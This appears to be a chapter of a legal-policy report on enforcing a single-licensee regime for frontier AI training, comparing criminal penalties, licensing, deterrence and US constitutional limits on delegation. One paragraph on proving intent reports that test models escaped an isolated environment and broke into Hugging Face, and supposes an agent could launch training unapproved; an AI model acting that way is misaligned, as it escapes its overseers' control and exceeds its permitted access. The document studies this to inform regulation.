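An outright prohibition relies mainly on criminal law. Prosecutors usually act after somebody has broken the rule, and they must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For serious crimes, they usually must also prove a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness. A licensing regulator can act earlier by refusing an application, inspecting a data centre, suspending a permit or ordering a supplier to cut off computing power. It also needs less proof, and applicants normally have to show that they qualify.

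The two methods overlap. Legislators can make it a crime to plan a forbidden act, so police need not wait for a training run to finish. For example, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), US Senator Hawley's bill to ban trade in AI technology with China, covers attempts, conspiracies and anyone who helps. Most licensing laws also make it a crime to work without a licence, so drafters are choosing how much to rely on each method.

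### What prosecutors must prove

Juries convicted two doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, of prescribing opioids outside normal medical practice. Both held DEA registrations, which let them prescribe these drugs to patients who needed them. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the government argued that it could convict a doctor who had not made an objectively reasonable effort to practise properly. The Supreme Court rejected that test because it would make a doctor's guilt depend on what a reasonable colleague would have believed. Once a defendant produces evidence that he was authorised, prosecutors must prove that he knowingly or intentionally acted without authorisation. Appeals courts then threw out all of Kahn's convictions and some of Ruan's, about six years after Ruan's trial.

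An open licensing law for AI would lead to similar disputes. A company with a training permit might add a feature that its application left out, then say that it had read the permit differently. Prosecutors would have to prove that its managers knew the permit didn't cover the feature. Under a single-licensee law, no company could make this defense, because none would have a permit and any large training run outside the international developer would be plainly illegal.

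Prosecutors would still have to prove that the defendant knew how large the training run was. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a man who owned an unregistered machine gun was guilty only if he knew it could fire automatically. A court would probably read a training ban the same way. Managers could claim they had planned a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP and lost track of the total, especially if several teams had trained the model in stages.

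Registration makes that excuse harder to believe. A company that had registered a smaller run under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft and then passed the threshold would have to explain why the run exceeded what it had registered. If the law also required developers to keep a running total of the compute they used, falsifying that total could be a separate crime that is much easier to prove.

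Drafters should also choose carefully which mental state the offense requires. Hawley's China bill punishes people who act "willfully", which in American criminal law usually means they knew their conduct was unlawful. "Knowingly" usually requires only that they knew the facts. The difference would matter little for the head of an AI company, who has lawyers, but it could determine whether a junior engineer is convicted if her manager had told her the company had permission.

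Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets a lower standard. According to Tom's Guide, it would punish certain people who break the law recklessly, which normally means that they knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. That makes sense for superintelligence, since nobody can know before training exactly what a system will be able to do. But a jury would have to decide whether a defendant recklessly risked building something that exceeds human performance "across most domains". The defendant would certainly argue that this wording is too vague for people to tell what it forbids, and courts can strike down a criminal law for that reason. A compute threshold is a safer basis for a crime. A capability test is better suited to a regulator, which can correct its mistakes.

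Intent is even harder to establish if no person decided to break the rule. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts. An AI agent capable of that might start or enlarge a training run without anyone's approval. Unless its developers had knowingly taken that risk, prosecutors might have nobody to charge. A regulator could order the run to stop without showing that anyone intended it.

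### The penalties in the American drafts

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft has the widest gap between penalties. The minimum felony sentence for training after being refused a permit is ten times the maximum misdemeanour sentence for never applying, so a company that expected a refusal would be better off not applying. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions and lying in an application are also felonies.

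Mowshowitz thinks the heavier sentences are probably justified, because the government would have to prove that people knowingly broke the rules or openly defied them. He accepts that an engineer who ignores a permit condition may not deserve ten years, and hopes prosecutors would pursue managers instead. Jules Robins worried instead that the punishments were fairly light for some violations that could prove pivotal.

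The draft would also let injured people sue developers without proving negligence, and a developer could not defend itself by saying that it had not foreseen the model's behaviour. Such lawsuits are useful after limited accidents, but they would do much less to deter a developer from risking damage so large that it could never pay for it, or that would leave nobody to sue.

The Sanders and Casar bill is harsher on companies. It includes a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. The state could also take intellectual property and other company assets connected with a violation. The maximum sentence of 20 years applies to certain company decision-makers and to people acting outside any company. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026) reports that other employees would face a ten-year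 ban from the industry and that the bill would forbid anyone to fund superintelligence. The funding ban could help enforcement, because investors can withdraw their money long before a model exists.

The sponsors themselves compare these prison terms to the penalties for nuclear weapons in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, incorrectly attributes the comparison to press coverage. The comparison slightly understates current law, under which anyone who builds an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years in prison.

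Dissolving a company is also difficult to undo. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing an investigation into Enron, and the firm lost most of its business. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Prosecutors who remember that case might hesitate to seek the dissolution of a company whose models thousands of other businesses use. A less drastic penalty might deter companies better if they expected prosecutors to use it.

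The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 in the U.S. Congress would fine a developer "not less than $1,000,000 per day", with no maximum, for not joining the Energy Department's testing programme or for deploying a system without joining. Because the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run, the fines could begin well before deployment. The penalty clause does not mention prison, and it doesn't specify who would impose the fine or whether the developer must have known that it was breaking the law.

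Daily fines can also take a long time to collect. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), a gas company had stored mercury without a permit, a crime punishable by a fine of up to $50,000 a day. The trial judge calculated a maximum fine of $38.1 million for 762 days, though the jury had not decided how long the violation lasted. The Supreme Court held that a jury must decide any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. Even if the AI fine were civil, a company would probably demand a jury, citing the Court's 2024 decision on civil fines for securities fraud.

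A suspension order is faster than a criminal prosecution. The Secretary of Commerce could issue one under the FRONTIER Act, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. The House text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The Secretary would therefore need evidence about a particular model to justify an order, and that evidence may not exist until training is well advanced. Under a single-licensee law, an inspector would only need to show that the training run was too large and had no permit.

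| Draft | Conduct | Main penalties or orders |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Training after a refusal | 10 to 25 years in prison |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Using or improving a frontier model without a permit | 6 months to a year, plus fines |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Breaking the ban or the pause | Up to 20 years; ten-year industry ban for other staff; forfeiture and dissolution for companies |
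| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Staying out of the testing programme, or deploying without joining it | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Developing a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days |

### A worked example of deterrence

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that an illegal training run takes 180 days and that the company expects to make $5 billion from the finished model after training costs. The law imposes a fine of $1 million a day, and the company has a 50% chance of getting caught. The full fine is $180 million, so the expected fine is $90 million, or less than 2% of the expected profit. To cancel out the profit at the same chance of detection, the fine would have to be $10 billion, or about $56 million a day.

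Even if the state caught 95% of violators, the expected fine would be only $171 million, still too small to deter them. The result changes if the state takes away the finished model before the company earns anything from it, or if a supplier has to cut off the computing power. The table assumes that the supplier acts halfway through training, when the company has spent $500 million and owes 90 days of fines.

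| What happens to a company that gets caught | Expected result at 50% detection | Expected result at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| It pays the daily fine and keeps the model | $4.9 billion profit | $4.8 billion profit |
| A supplier cuts off the run halfway | $2.2 billion profit | $0.3 billion loss |
| It pays the fine and forfeits the finished model | $1.9 billion profit | $0.9 billion loss |

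Forfeiting a finished model costs the company slightly more than having training cut off early, which makes forfeiture the stronger deterrent. But by the time of forfeiture, the dangerous model exists and somebody may have copied it. An early cut-off prevents the company from finishing the model, so it seems better for public safety.

Regulators have some precedent for ordering a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the facial-recognition models it had built with customers' photos. A training law could automatically require the destruction of any model trained illegally, though inspectors could never be sure of finding every copy.

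A supplier is also easier to deter than the developer. If most of the $1 billion goes on renting machines and the cloud provider keeps 30% of it, the provider makes at most $300 million from the illegal run, while the developer hopes to make $5 billion. If the provider would lose its licence to operate large data centres for helping, it would be risking its whole business for a small share of the gain. It would therefore have good reason to check what its customers are doing. The state would still have to inspect data centres that developers own themselves.

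Prison affects the people who make the decision more directly, because a company may be able to pay an executive's legal bills but can't serve the sentence. Suppose prosecutors convict 60% of the executives they catch. At 50% detection, an executive who approves the run has a 30% chance of conviction. The sentence would be at least ten years in prison under the Center for AI Policy's felony provision, and no more than a year under the misdemeanour provision.

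Large runs also need many employees, and some of them might report the crime. The Los Angeles Times reported that supporters of the Sanders and Casar bill included current employees of AI companies, among them Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems. A company planning a secret run would have to hide it from employees with similar views. Protecting whistleblowers is an inexpensive way to improve detection, and rewarding people for information might improve it further.

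### The chance of detection and the size of the penalty

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He found much more evidence that people respond to a higher chance of getting caught than to harsher punishment, and concluded that lengthening already long prison sentences deters very little additional crime. On this evidence, raising the maximum sentence from 20 years to 25 would achieve less than hiring more inspectors.

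Most of that research concerns ordinary crimes such as theft and assault. A company planning a billion-dollar project thinks further ahead than most people who commit those crimes, so it may respond more to the size of a penalty. The worked example also shows that even a certain penalty deters little if it is trivial. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined earlier studies of corporate crime and found the most consistent effects when authorities used several measures together, with more mixed results for laws or punishments alone.

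In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explain how a regulator might combine such measures. They recommend starting with persuasion and, if a company does not comply, moving up to warnings, civil penalties, prosecution, licence suspension and finally revocation. The regulator returns to milder measures when the company cooperates. Companies have reason to respond to the mild measures because they know harsher ones are available. A company also knows that a regulator whose only power is to shut it down will rarely do so over a late report.

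Escalating penalties suit data-centre operators and developers working below the frontier, because a regulator will deal with them many times. They work poorly against an unlicensed frontier run, since a company that gets a warning on day 60 of a 100-day run may be able to finish before the regulator tries the next penalty. In these cases the state should stop the training first and then decide how severely to punish those responsible.

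### Disciplining the only licensee

The international developer needs different treatment, partly because its immunity might rule out prosecution. Licensing avoids much of that difficulty if the developer must hold a licence. But if the regulator revokes that licence, all lawful frontier training in the country stops. The staff may leave, member governments will complain, and the regulator may lose its main reason to exist. Revoking one company's licence would be much less disruptive in an industry with ten licensees.

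The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem for its auditors because developers could replace one that lost its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke an auditor's licence on certain findings, including that its plan is materially misleading or that a change has compromised its independence from the industry. The same rule would be much harsher for a sole developer, and a regulator might avoid making the finding that triggers revocation.

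The regulator would be more willing to act if it could impose smaller penalties. It could withhold approval at the next hold point, as the French nuclear regulator did with ITER, or reduce the developer's annual compute allowance. If training and deployment had separate permits, it could also suspend a training run while hospitals and laboratories kept using the developer's existing models.

Suspension should be automatic for the most serious breaches. If the developer refused to admit an inspector or exceeded its approved compute, its training permit would lapse until the regulator restored it. An official worried about blame would then have to sign an order to let a risky run continue, rather than an order to stop it.

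American administrative law could delay an agency trying to stop licensed training unless the statute is clear. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must usually give a licensee written notice and a chance to correct the problem before suspending its licence. The Act makes exceptions for wilful violations and public safety, but the developer could dispute whether they applied. A licence for continuing work also stays in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application. The training law should therefore provide for immediate suspension and require a separate permit for each run, so that an old permit cannot cover new training.

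Ayres and Braithwaite also worry that regulators become too close to the companies they supervise, and they recommend giving public-interest groups access to information and the power to bring enforcement actions. That seems especially important where one agency supervises one developer for years. The 2024 draft gives an official legal standing to challenge the agency's head. That official could do some of this work, but an outside group would have less to fear from the agency.

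### Combining the two

Licensing looks better for stopping a training run, and criminal law for dealing with people who deliberately evade the regulator, so a training law should use both. It should require data-centre operators to report large runs and cut off any that lack a permit, or risk losing their own licences. It should keep the illustrative redraft's felony for knowingly training without a permit, and make the company give up the model. Late reports and careless record-keeping could lead to warnings and civil fines.

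The law should specify long prison terms only for people who plan or direct an illegal run. If every engineer risked ten years in prison, some would refuse to take part, but those who had already helped would be afraid to come forward. A shorter sentence, or immunity for the first employee to report the run, would make reporting less risky for them. Competition authorities use a similar method against cartels, where the evidence is also mostly inside the companies.

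Criminal penalties are also useful when a government neglects the regulator. As with the TikTok law, one administration's promise not to prosecute would not bind the next, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, which is longer than a presidential term. A presidential pardon or a valid licence would remove the threat of later prosecution. Congress cannot limit the pardon power by statute, but it can refuse to let any official license a second developer.

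## How much of the decision may Congress hand to an agency or an international body?

Congress would not need to write an exclusive rule if a federal agency could adopt one under existing law. An agency might act within months and would not need 60 votes in the Senate. But the Supreme Court has become much less willing to let agencies find large new powers in old statutes. If Congress passes a new law instead, it must still decide how much to leave to officials, and whether the international developer's member states may later change the rules without going back to Congress.

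### Could an agency act under existing law?

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court first used the term in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base its limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". For decades the EPA took this to mean equipment or practices that made each plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it set limits so strict that owners of coal plants would have to run them less and shift production to gas, wind or solar power. The agency expected coal's share of American electricity to fall from 38% to 27% by 2030.

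Six justices held that the EPA had exceeded its authority. They accepted that the word "system" could cover a shift between fuels, but they did not believe Congress would have made such an important choice through a vague phrase in a little-used section. Congress had also considered and rejected similar schemes. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress uses broad words because it cannot foresee every problem. Her argument seems at least as strong for AI, since most of the statutes an agency might cite are decades older than the technology.

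In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court held on 20 February 2026, by six votes to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorise tariffs. The Act lets a president, rather than an agency, "regulate" importation during a declared emergency, and President Trump had used it to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country.

The six justices disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. He pointed out that no president had used the Act for tariffs in half a century, and that the government itself estimated the stakes in trillions of dollars. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open*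 (2026) describes the majority as sharply split over the doctrine.

An agency that tried to reserve frontier training for one developer would have trouble with either group. The 1977 Act lets a president act through licences and covers prohibitions as well as regulation. But the emergency must come mainly from outside the United States, and the powers apply to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Those powers might be enough to stop a foreign company from renting American chips, but they are poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model in its own data centre. Government lawyers could argue that foreign shareholders give foreigners an interest in the company's machines, but a court would probably be sceptical of a national training ban based on a few foreign-owned shares.

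A president might also try to use the Defense Production Act of 1950. Smith notes that the Biden administration used it in 2023 to demand reports from AI developers. The Act also lets the president steer scarce materials towards national defence, so a president might try to give an international developer first claim on advanced chips. But companies could still train on the chips they already owned, and Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically. Going from requiring reports to banning training would also expand the use of the Act, much as the EPA expanded its use of the Clean Air Act in 2015.

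A president could argue that an international AI treaty belongs to foreign affairs, where the executive has powers of its own. In the tariff case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, favoured an exception to the doctrine for foreign affairs. Roberts rejected it for tariffs because the Constitution gives the power to impose them to Congress alone, but he left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that touch foreign affairs, so the argument might still work for AI. However, the power to regulate a domestic industry also belongs to Congress, and a training ban would mostly affect American companies working at home. LawAI's conclusion that a full licensing scheme would probably need substantial new legislation still looks right.

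#### A licensing law that never mentions exclusivity

The doctrine would also apply after Congress passed an ordinary licensing law. If the law required a regulator to license developers who can train safely, and the regulator then announced that only an international body could ever do so, the refused companies would argue that the regulator had abolished an industry Congress wanted made safe. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration's authority over drugs and medical devices did not extend to tobacco, partly because the agency's own reasoning would have obliged it to ban cigarettes. This further weakens the weakest of the drafting routes, a licensing scheme that is formally open but in practice grants only one licence.

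Ordinary safety conditions are much less vulnerable. In January 2022, the Supreme Court blocked a vaccination-or-testing rule for 84 million workers but, on the same day, allowed a vaccination rule for staff at hospitals and other facilities that take federal health funds. The second rule resembled the health conditions that the responsible agency had always set. By the same reasoning, a regulator with a clear power to license training could probably require better security or more testing even if the statute didn't specifically mention either.

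The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill would tell the Energy Department to develop options for government oversight, including "potential nationalization", if superintelligence seems likely to arise, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Nationalisation would come close to a monopoly on training. The clause would only require proposals and would not authorise the department to carry them out, though a future administration might be tempted to read it more broadly.

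### What may a new statute leave to the regulator?

The Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress. The nondelegation doctrine stops Congress from passing that power to others, but in practice courts allow broad delegations. Since *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the test has been whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the official who fills in the rest. The Supreme Court struck down two delegations in 1935 and has not struck one down on this ground since. In 1943 it upheld a broadcasting law that told the regulator to license radio stations as the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" required.

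*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) confirmed the lenient test. Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets their payments every three months, and the statute sets no maximum rate. Six justices upheld the scheme because Congress had specified whom the fund should help and which kinds of services it should fund, and because the FCC must raise an amount "sufficient" for those purposes, which means neither too little nor too much.

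The vote was closer than earlier results might suggest, with Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissenting. Gorsuch had already set out a stricter test in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). That case concerned a law that let the Attorney General decide how new registration rules would apply to perhaps half a million sex offenders convicted before it passed. The Court upheld Gundy's conviction five to three, but only four justices endorsed the delegation. Alito cast the fifth vote and said he would be willing to reconsider the Court's approach.

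Gorsuch would require Congress to make the policy decision itself whenever a law governs private conduct. Officials could then fill in details or find the facts that determine whether the law applies. Roberts joined Gorsuch's dissent in 2019 but voted to uphold the phone fund in 2025, so the stricter test does not currently have a majority. But a training monopoly might have to survive for decades, and drafters would be unwise to rely on the Court's current membership.

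#### Four clauses compared

The table compares four possible wordings for the central clause of a training law. A clause can give the regulator enough guidance to satisfy the intelligible-principle test but still be too vague to authorise a monopoly under the major questions doctrine.

| Clause | Would it pass the intelligible-principle test? | Does it clearly authorise a monopoly? | Who chooses the developer? |
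|---|---|---|---|
| "License whom the public interest requires" | Probably, given the broadcasting case | No | The regulator |
| "License the one developer best able to train safely" | Probably | Yes | The regulator |
| "License only a treaty body with a sole mandate, no private owners and open membership" | Yes | Yes | Congress, though the regulator decides whether a body fits |
| "License only the body established by the named treaty" | Yes | Yes | Congress |

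The second clause is more open to legal challenge than its place in the table suggests. It clearly authorises a monopoly, but it lets an official decide which organisation will control perhaps the most valuable technology in the world. That would make it a very good case for a court that wanted to revive the nondelegation doctrine. The last clause would satisfy even Gorsuch's test, because Congress has made the choice and officials only have to check whether the treaty is in force and whether the applicant is the body the treaty created.

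Naming the international developer in the statute does not settle the delegation question. Someone must still judge whether a particular training run is safe enough, set the hold points, decide whether a large model counts as a narrow system, and decide how much compute the developer may use each year. These decisions could matter more than the licensee's identity, since the same licensing clause could lead to a careful developer under strict supervision or a reckless one under a permissive regulator.

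The law's guiding principle can be short. It could require the regulator to refuse a training run unless the evidence shows that the developer can stop the run and keep control of the weights, and that earlier, smaller systems behaved as predicted. Courts have accepted much looser standards. An instruction to approve whatever serves "the interests of humanity" would give the regulator no useful guidance, even if a court upheld it.

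#### When an agency defines the crime

Lowering a compute threshold turns lawful work into a possible felony. If Congress sets the limit at 10^26 FLOP and the regulator cuts it to 3 × 10^25, people could go to prison for a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP even though Congress never voted on the lower limit.

*Touby v. United States* (1991) is the closest precedent. The defendants had made Euphoria, a stimulant that the government had placed in Schedule I under an emergency procedure. They argued that Congress could not let the Attorney General decide what counted as a crime. The Court unanimously rejected this argument. It did not decide whether criminal rules need more than an intelligible principle, because it thought this law would pass a stricter test anyway.

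Several limits persuaded the Court. The Attorney General had to consider the drug's pattern of abuse and its risk to public health, and find that the order was necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. He also had to publish 30 days' notice and consult the health department. The order lasted for a year and could be extended by six months. A defendant could challenge the order during a prosecution.

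A training law could copy most of this. The regulator would have to find that systems below the existing threshold had reached a listed capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and publish the evidence except where doing so would be dangerous. Thirty days' notice would let a company finish a nearly complete run, but not start and finish a large one. The regulator could also issue a separate order suspending any run that had to stop sooner.

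The expiry date on temporary drug orders is harder to copy for AI training. A temporary order was acceptable for drugs because the government could use the year to complete the permanent procedure. If a lower compute threshold expired while Congress was still debating it, companies could resume training dangerous systems. The law might let a reduction last for two or three years and require a full rule-making, with public comment and judicial review, before the regulator makes it permanent. Permanent drug scheduling already works this way, and a similar procedure for AI would let the regulator continue the restriction without waiting for Congress.

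### Who should change the threshold?

Two recent bills take opposite approaches. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets the initial threshold for an advanced system at 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Biometric Update reports that it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Like a bill, a joint resolution must pass both chambers and go to the president for signature. The proposal would therefore have little legal force of its own, though it would give Congress a text and supporting evidence.

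This arrangement almost eliminates the delegation problem because Congress makes every change, but it also makes change slow. Smith considers speed perhaps the most important attribute of an AI regulator. The bill's testing programme would last seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the compute needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, matching the capability of a model trained at the original threshold would take only about 7 × 10^22 operations by the end of the programme, less than a thousandth of the legal limit.

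The Sanders–Casar bill sets an initial threshold of 10^25 operations and has the secretary of its new department adjust it every year, as The Standard reports. Since breaking the bill's pause can mean prison, this power needs limits like those in *Touby*, most importantly a criterion for the adjustment. Congress could probably meet that requirement by telling the secretary to keep the threshold at a constant level of capability. Letting the secretary pick whatever number seems appropriate would invite a legal challenge.

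A secretary who can adjust the threshold can also loosen the law. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^27 would let companies train models a hundred times larger without entering the scheme. No defendant would complain about that change, and it might be hard to find anyone else with a right to sue. Courts would therefore review reductions much more actively than increases, although increases are the greater danger to an international monopoly. The illustrative redraft avoids this imbalance by leaving every increase to Congress.

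Congress cannot delegate decisions to the regulator and let one chamber veto them. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Congress could instead let the regulator's change take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it. Congress already has that power over most federal rules, but the president can veto the resolution, so such resolutions succeed mainly when a new administration wants to undo its predecessor's rules.

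A better compromise is for Congress to set a range. In the tariff case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that Congress normally limits the tariffs it authorises, for example to 15% for 150 days, and requires an investigation first. A training law could similarly let the regulator lower the threshold from 10^26 to any figure down to 10^24, after specified findings. If the regulator halved the threshold every eight months, it would reach 10^24 in about four and a half years. Any further reduction would then need a vote in Congress, which seems reasonable because it would start to affect ordinary businesses and universities.

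Congress could avoid most delegation by writing the reductions into the statute as a timetable. If the threshold started at 10^26 and halved every eight months, it would be about 3.5 × 10^25 after one year and 4.4 × 10^24 after three. Companies could plan for this, and nobody could stop the reductions by delaying a vote. But the threshold would keep falling even if algorithms stopped improving. Congress might let the regulator postpone one reduction for up to a year if it published a finding that progress had slowed, which would be a much smaller power than choosing the figure.

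### Can the regulator be independent?

ControlAI's American brief and *A Narrow Path* both call for a regulator with some independence from politicians. For ninety years Congress could create independent agencies by forbidding the president to fire their members except for serious failings. The Supreme Court upheld that restriction for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

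On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three. Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026) explains that limits on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners violate the separation of powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* predicts that the decision will end removal protection for members of other commissions with executive power, including the power to issue binding regulations, bring cases in federal court or decide claims. An AI licensing agency would probably have all three powers.

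The exceptions look too narrow to cover an AI regulator. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Roberts gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of offices without executive power. An AI regulator would inspect companies and order them to stop work, which is much closer to what the FTC does than to a central bank's management of the money supply.

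Any decision left to an American regulator is therefore likely to be the president's in the end. This changes little for the Sanders–Casar bill, which gives its powers to a cabinet secretary, or the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which relies on the Energy Secretary, because presidents could always dismiss cabinet secretaries. It matters much more for ControlAI's brief, because a president could fire members of the board that sets thresholds until the rest agreed to raise them. The randomly chosen panels that decide applications in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft might also lose any protection from dismissal, though the law on junior officials is less settled.

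A fired regulator's successor would still have to obey the statute. If it allows only the International Developer to train above a certain threshold, a president cannot authorise a second developer by replacing the head of the agency. But a successor who follows the president's wishes could approve the developer's risky runs, refuse its safe ones during a diplomatic dispute, or neglect inspections. *Slaughter* is therefore a strong reason to put the exclusive rule, the highest permitted threshold and the basic safety conditions in the Act.

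Congress can also protect a board from dismissal more easily if it only advises, because advising is not an exercise of executive power. Sanders and Casar propose an expert board to give their department independent scientific and technical advice. The law could require the regulator to publish the board's advice before approving a run or changing a threshold, and to give reasons for rejecting it. The president would still make the final decision, but a court could examine the reasons, and members of Congress would know that the experts had disagreed.

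### Can the treaty's members set the rules?

If the president can control every American regulator, advocates of a monopoly may want to give important decisions to an international body whose staff the president cannot dismiss. Doing so would create a harder delegation problem, because the people making the decisions would not answer to any American voter or official.

The best-known case is *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, required rich countries to stop producing methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005. Member countries could approve exceptions for critical uses, such as treating the soil in strawberry fields. In 2004 they agreed how much the United States could use, and the EPA wrote a rule to implement the exception. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because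 it thought the rule allowed more new production than the members' decisions permitted.

The court held that those decisions were political commitments between governments, which other members could pursue through negotiation, and not law that it could enforce. If the decisions had bound the EPA directly, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body. The court said that this would raise serious constitutional problems, and it interpreted the statute to avoid them. The ruling therefore does not establish that such a delegation is unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

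The last sentence of the illustrative redraft requires the regulator to refuse any permit that "the treaty does not allow". If the members later voted to halve the developer's compute limit, an American court might hold that this sentence covers only the treaty as the Senate approved it, and not the new limit. Drafters would have to specify which of the members' later decisions bind the regulator and how they take effect.

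Legal scholars disagree about how much power Congress should delegate to international bodies. Curtis Bradley, in *International Delegations, the Structural Constitution, and Non-Self-Execution* (2003), worries that such delegation weakens accountability and lets decisions bypass the normal legislative process. He recommends a presumption that these bodies' decisions have no domestic legal effect until American institutions implement them. Oona Hathaway defends delegation in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (2008), arguing that critics overlook that the states involved consent to it and receive benefits in return. Edward Swaine, in *The Constitutionality of International Delegations* (2004), argues that sending some power abroad can serve the Constitution's aim of preventing power from being concentrated at home.

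Swaine's argument is unusually strong for AI, because one purpose of an international developer is to stop any single government from controlling the most powerful systems. But Hathaway's point about consent is weaker for a company or an engineer than for a state. The United States agrees to the treaty and can leave it, while an engineer may face prison because of a vote by foreign delegates. Bradley's presumption seems the safer rule for changes to criminal law.

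#### Following the treaty through an American rule

Congress has found a way to follow international decisions without making them law automatically. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to write a stricter timetable if the members of the Montreal Protocol agree to phase out a chemical faster. Congress had set 2000 as the date for ending production of the main ozone-destroying gases. The members agreed in 1992 to stop by 1996, and the EPA adopted that date the following year. American companies had to obey the EPA's rule, which they could challenge in an American court.

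The same method would suit compute thresholds. The redraft could add:

> If the treaty's members adopt a lower threshold, the Administrator shall propose it as a rule within 30 days, and shall adopt it after public comment unless the evidence shows that it would not reduce the risk of catastrophe. The Administrator may not adopt a threshold below 10^24 FLOP or raise any threshold.

An American official would take the legally binding step, Congress would supply the standard, and the members could not extend the ban to small models. *Consumers' Research* offers some support for this arrangement. In that case, the Court accepted a private company's role in calculating the figures behind the FCC's payments because the FCC supervises the company and makes the final decision. The drawback is that a president could block a reduction in the threshold by telling the Administrator to find that it would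 do no good. Other countries could then accuse the United States of breaking the treaty, and someone with a right to sue could ask a court to review the finding, but the lower threshold might not apply in the meantime.

The developer should have no vote on thresholds. In 2016 the same appeals court held that Congress could not let Amtrak, the passenger railway, help write standards for the freight railways it competes with for track. A company excluded from training would make a similar argument if the International Developer's managers could vote to enlarge its monopoly. Giving the vote to a separate treaty agency would reduce the problem.

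#### Admitting members and stopping runs

Other international decisions need less American legislation because they do not change what Americans may do. If the consortium admitted Brazil, the same training would remain illegal in the United States and the same organisation would hold the licence. Congress could leave ordinary admissions to the members. It might still want a vote on admitting a country under American sanctions, since the licence could then give that country access to technology that other laws withhold. Admitting a second developer would be a much bigger change because it would end the monopoly. Under the redraft's condition of a sole mandate, Congress would have to decide whether to allow it.

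A treaty inspectorate could also stop the International Developer's training without exercising power over the public if the developer's charter required its managers to obey the inspectorate, much as a company's managers must obey its board. American law would then only need to make compliance a condition of the permit. At a private company's data centre, American officials would have to give the order to shut down, although international inspectors could accompany them. If the inspectors entered and gave the order themselves, that would look like executive power exercised by people whom the president neither appoints nor controls, which *Slaughter* makes harder to defend.

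Each participating country would have to face its own version of this problem, and some constitutions permit more delegation. Germany's allows the federal legislature to transfer sovereign powers to international organisations by statute. Britain has no constitutional limit comparable to the nondelegation doctrine, but its courts can require Parliament to delegate powers in clear words. In *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), the British Supreme Court quashed orders that froze the assets of terrorism suspects. Ministers had made the orders under a 1946 Act that lets the government carry out decisions of the UN Security Council. The judges thought the Act's general terms did not authorise such a serious interference with people's rights. Parliament passed emergency legislation within two weeks, but Congress would probably struggle to act as quickly.

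## Can a national ban stop training abroad?

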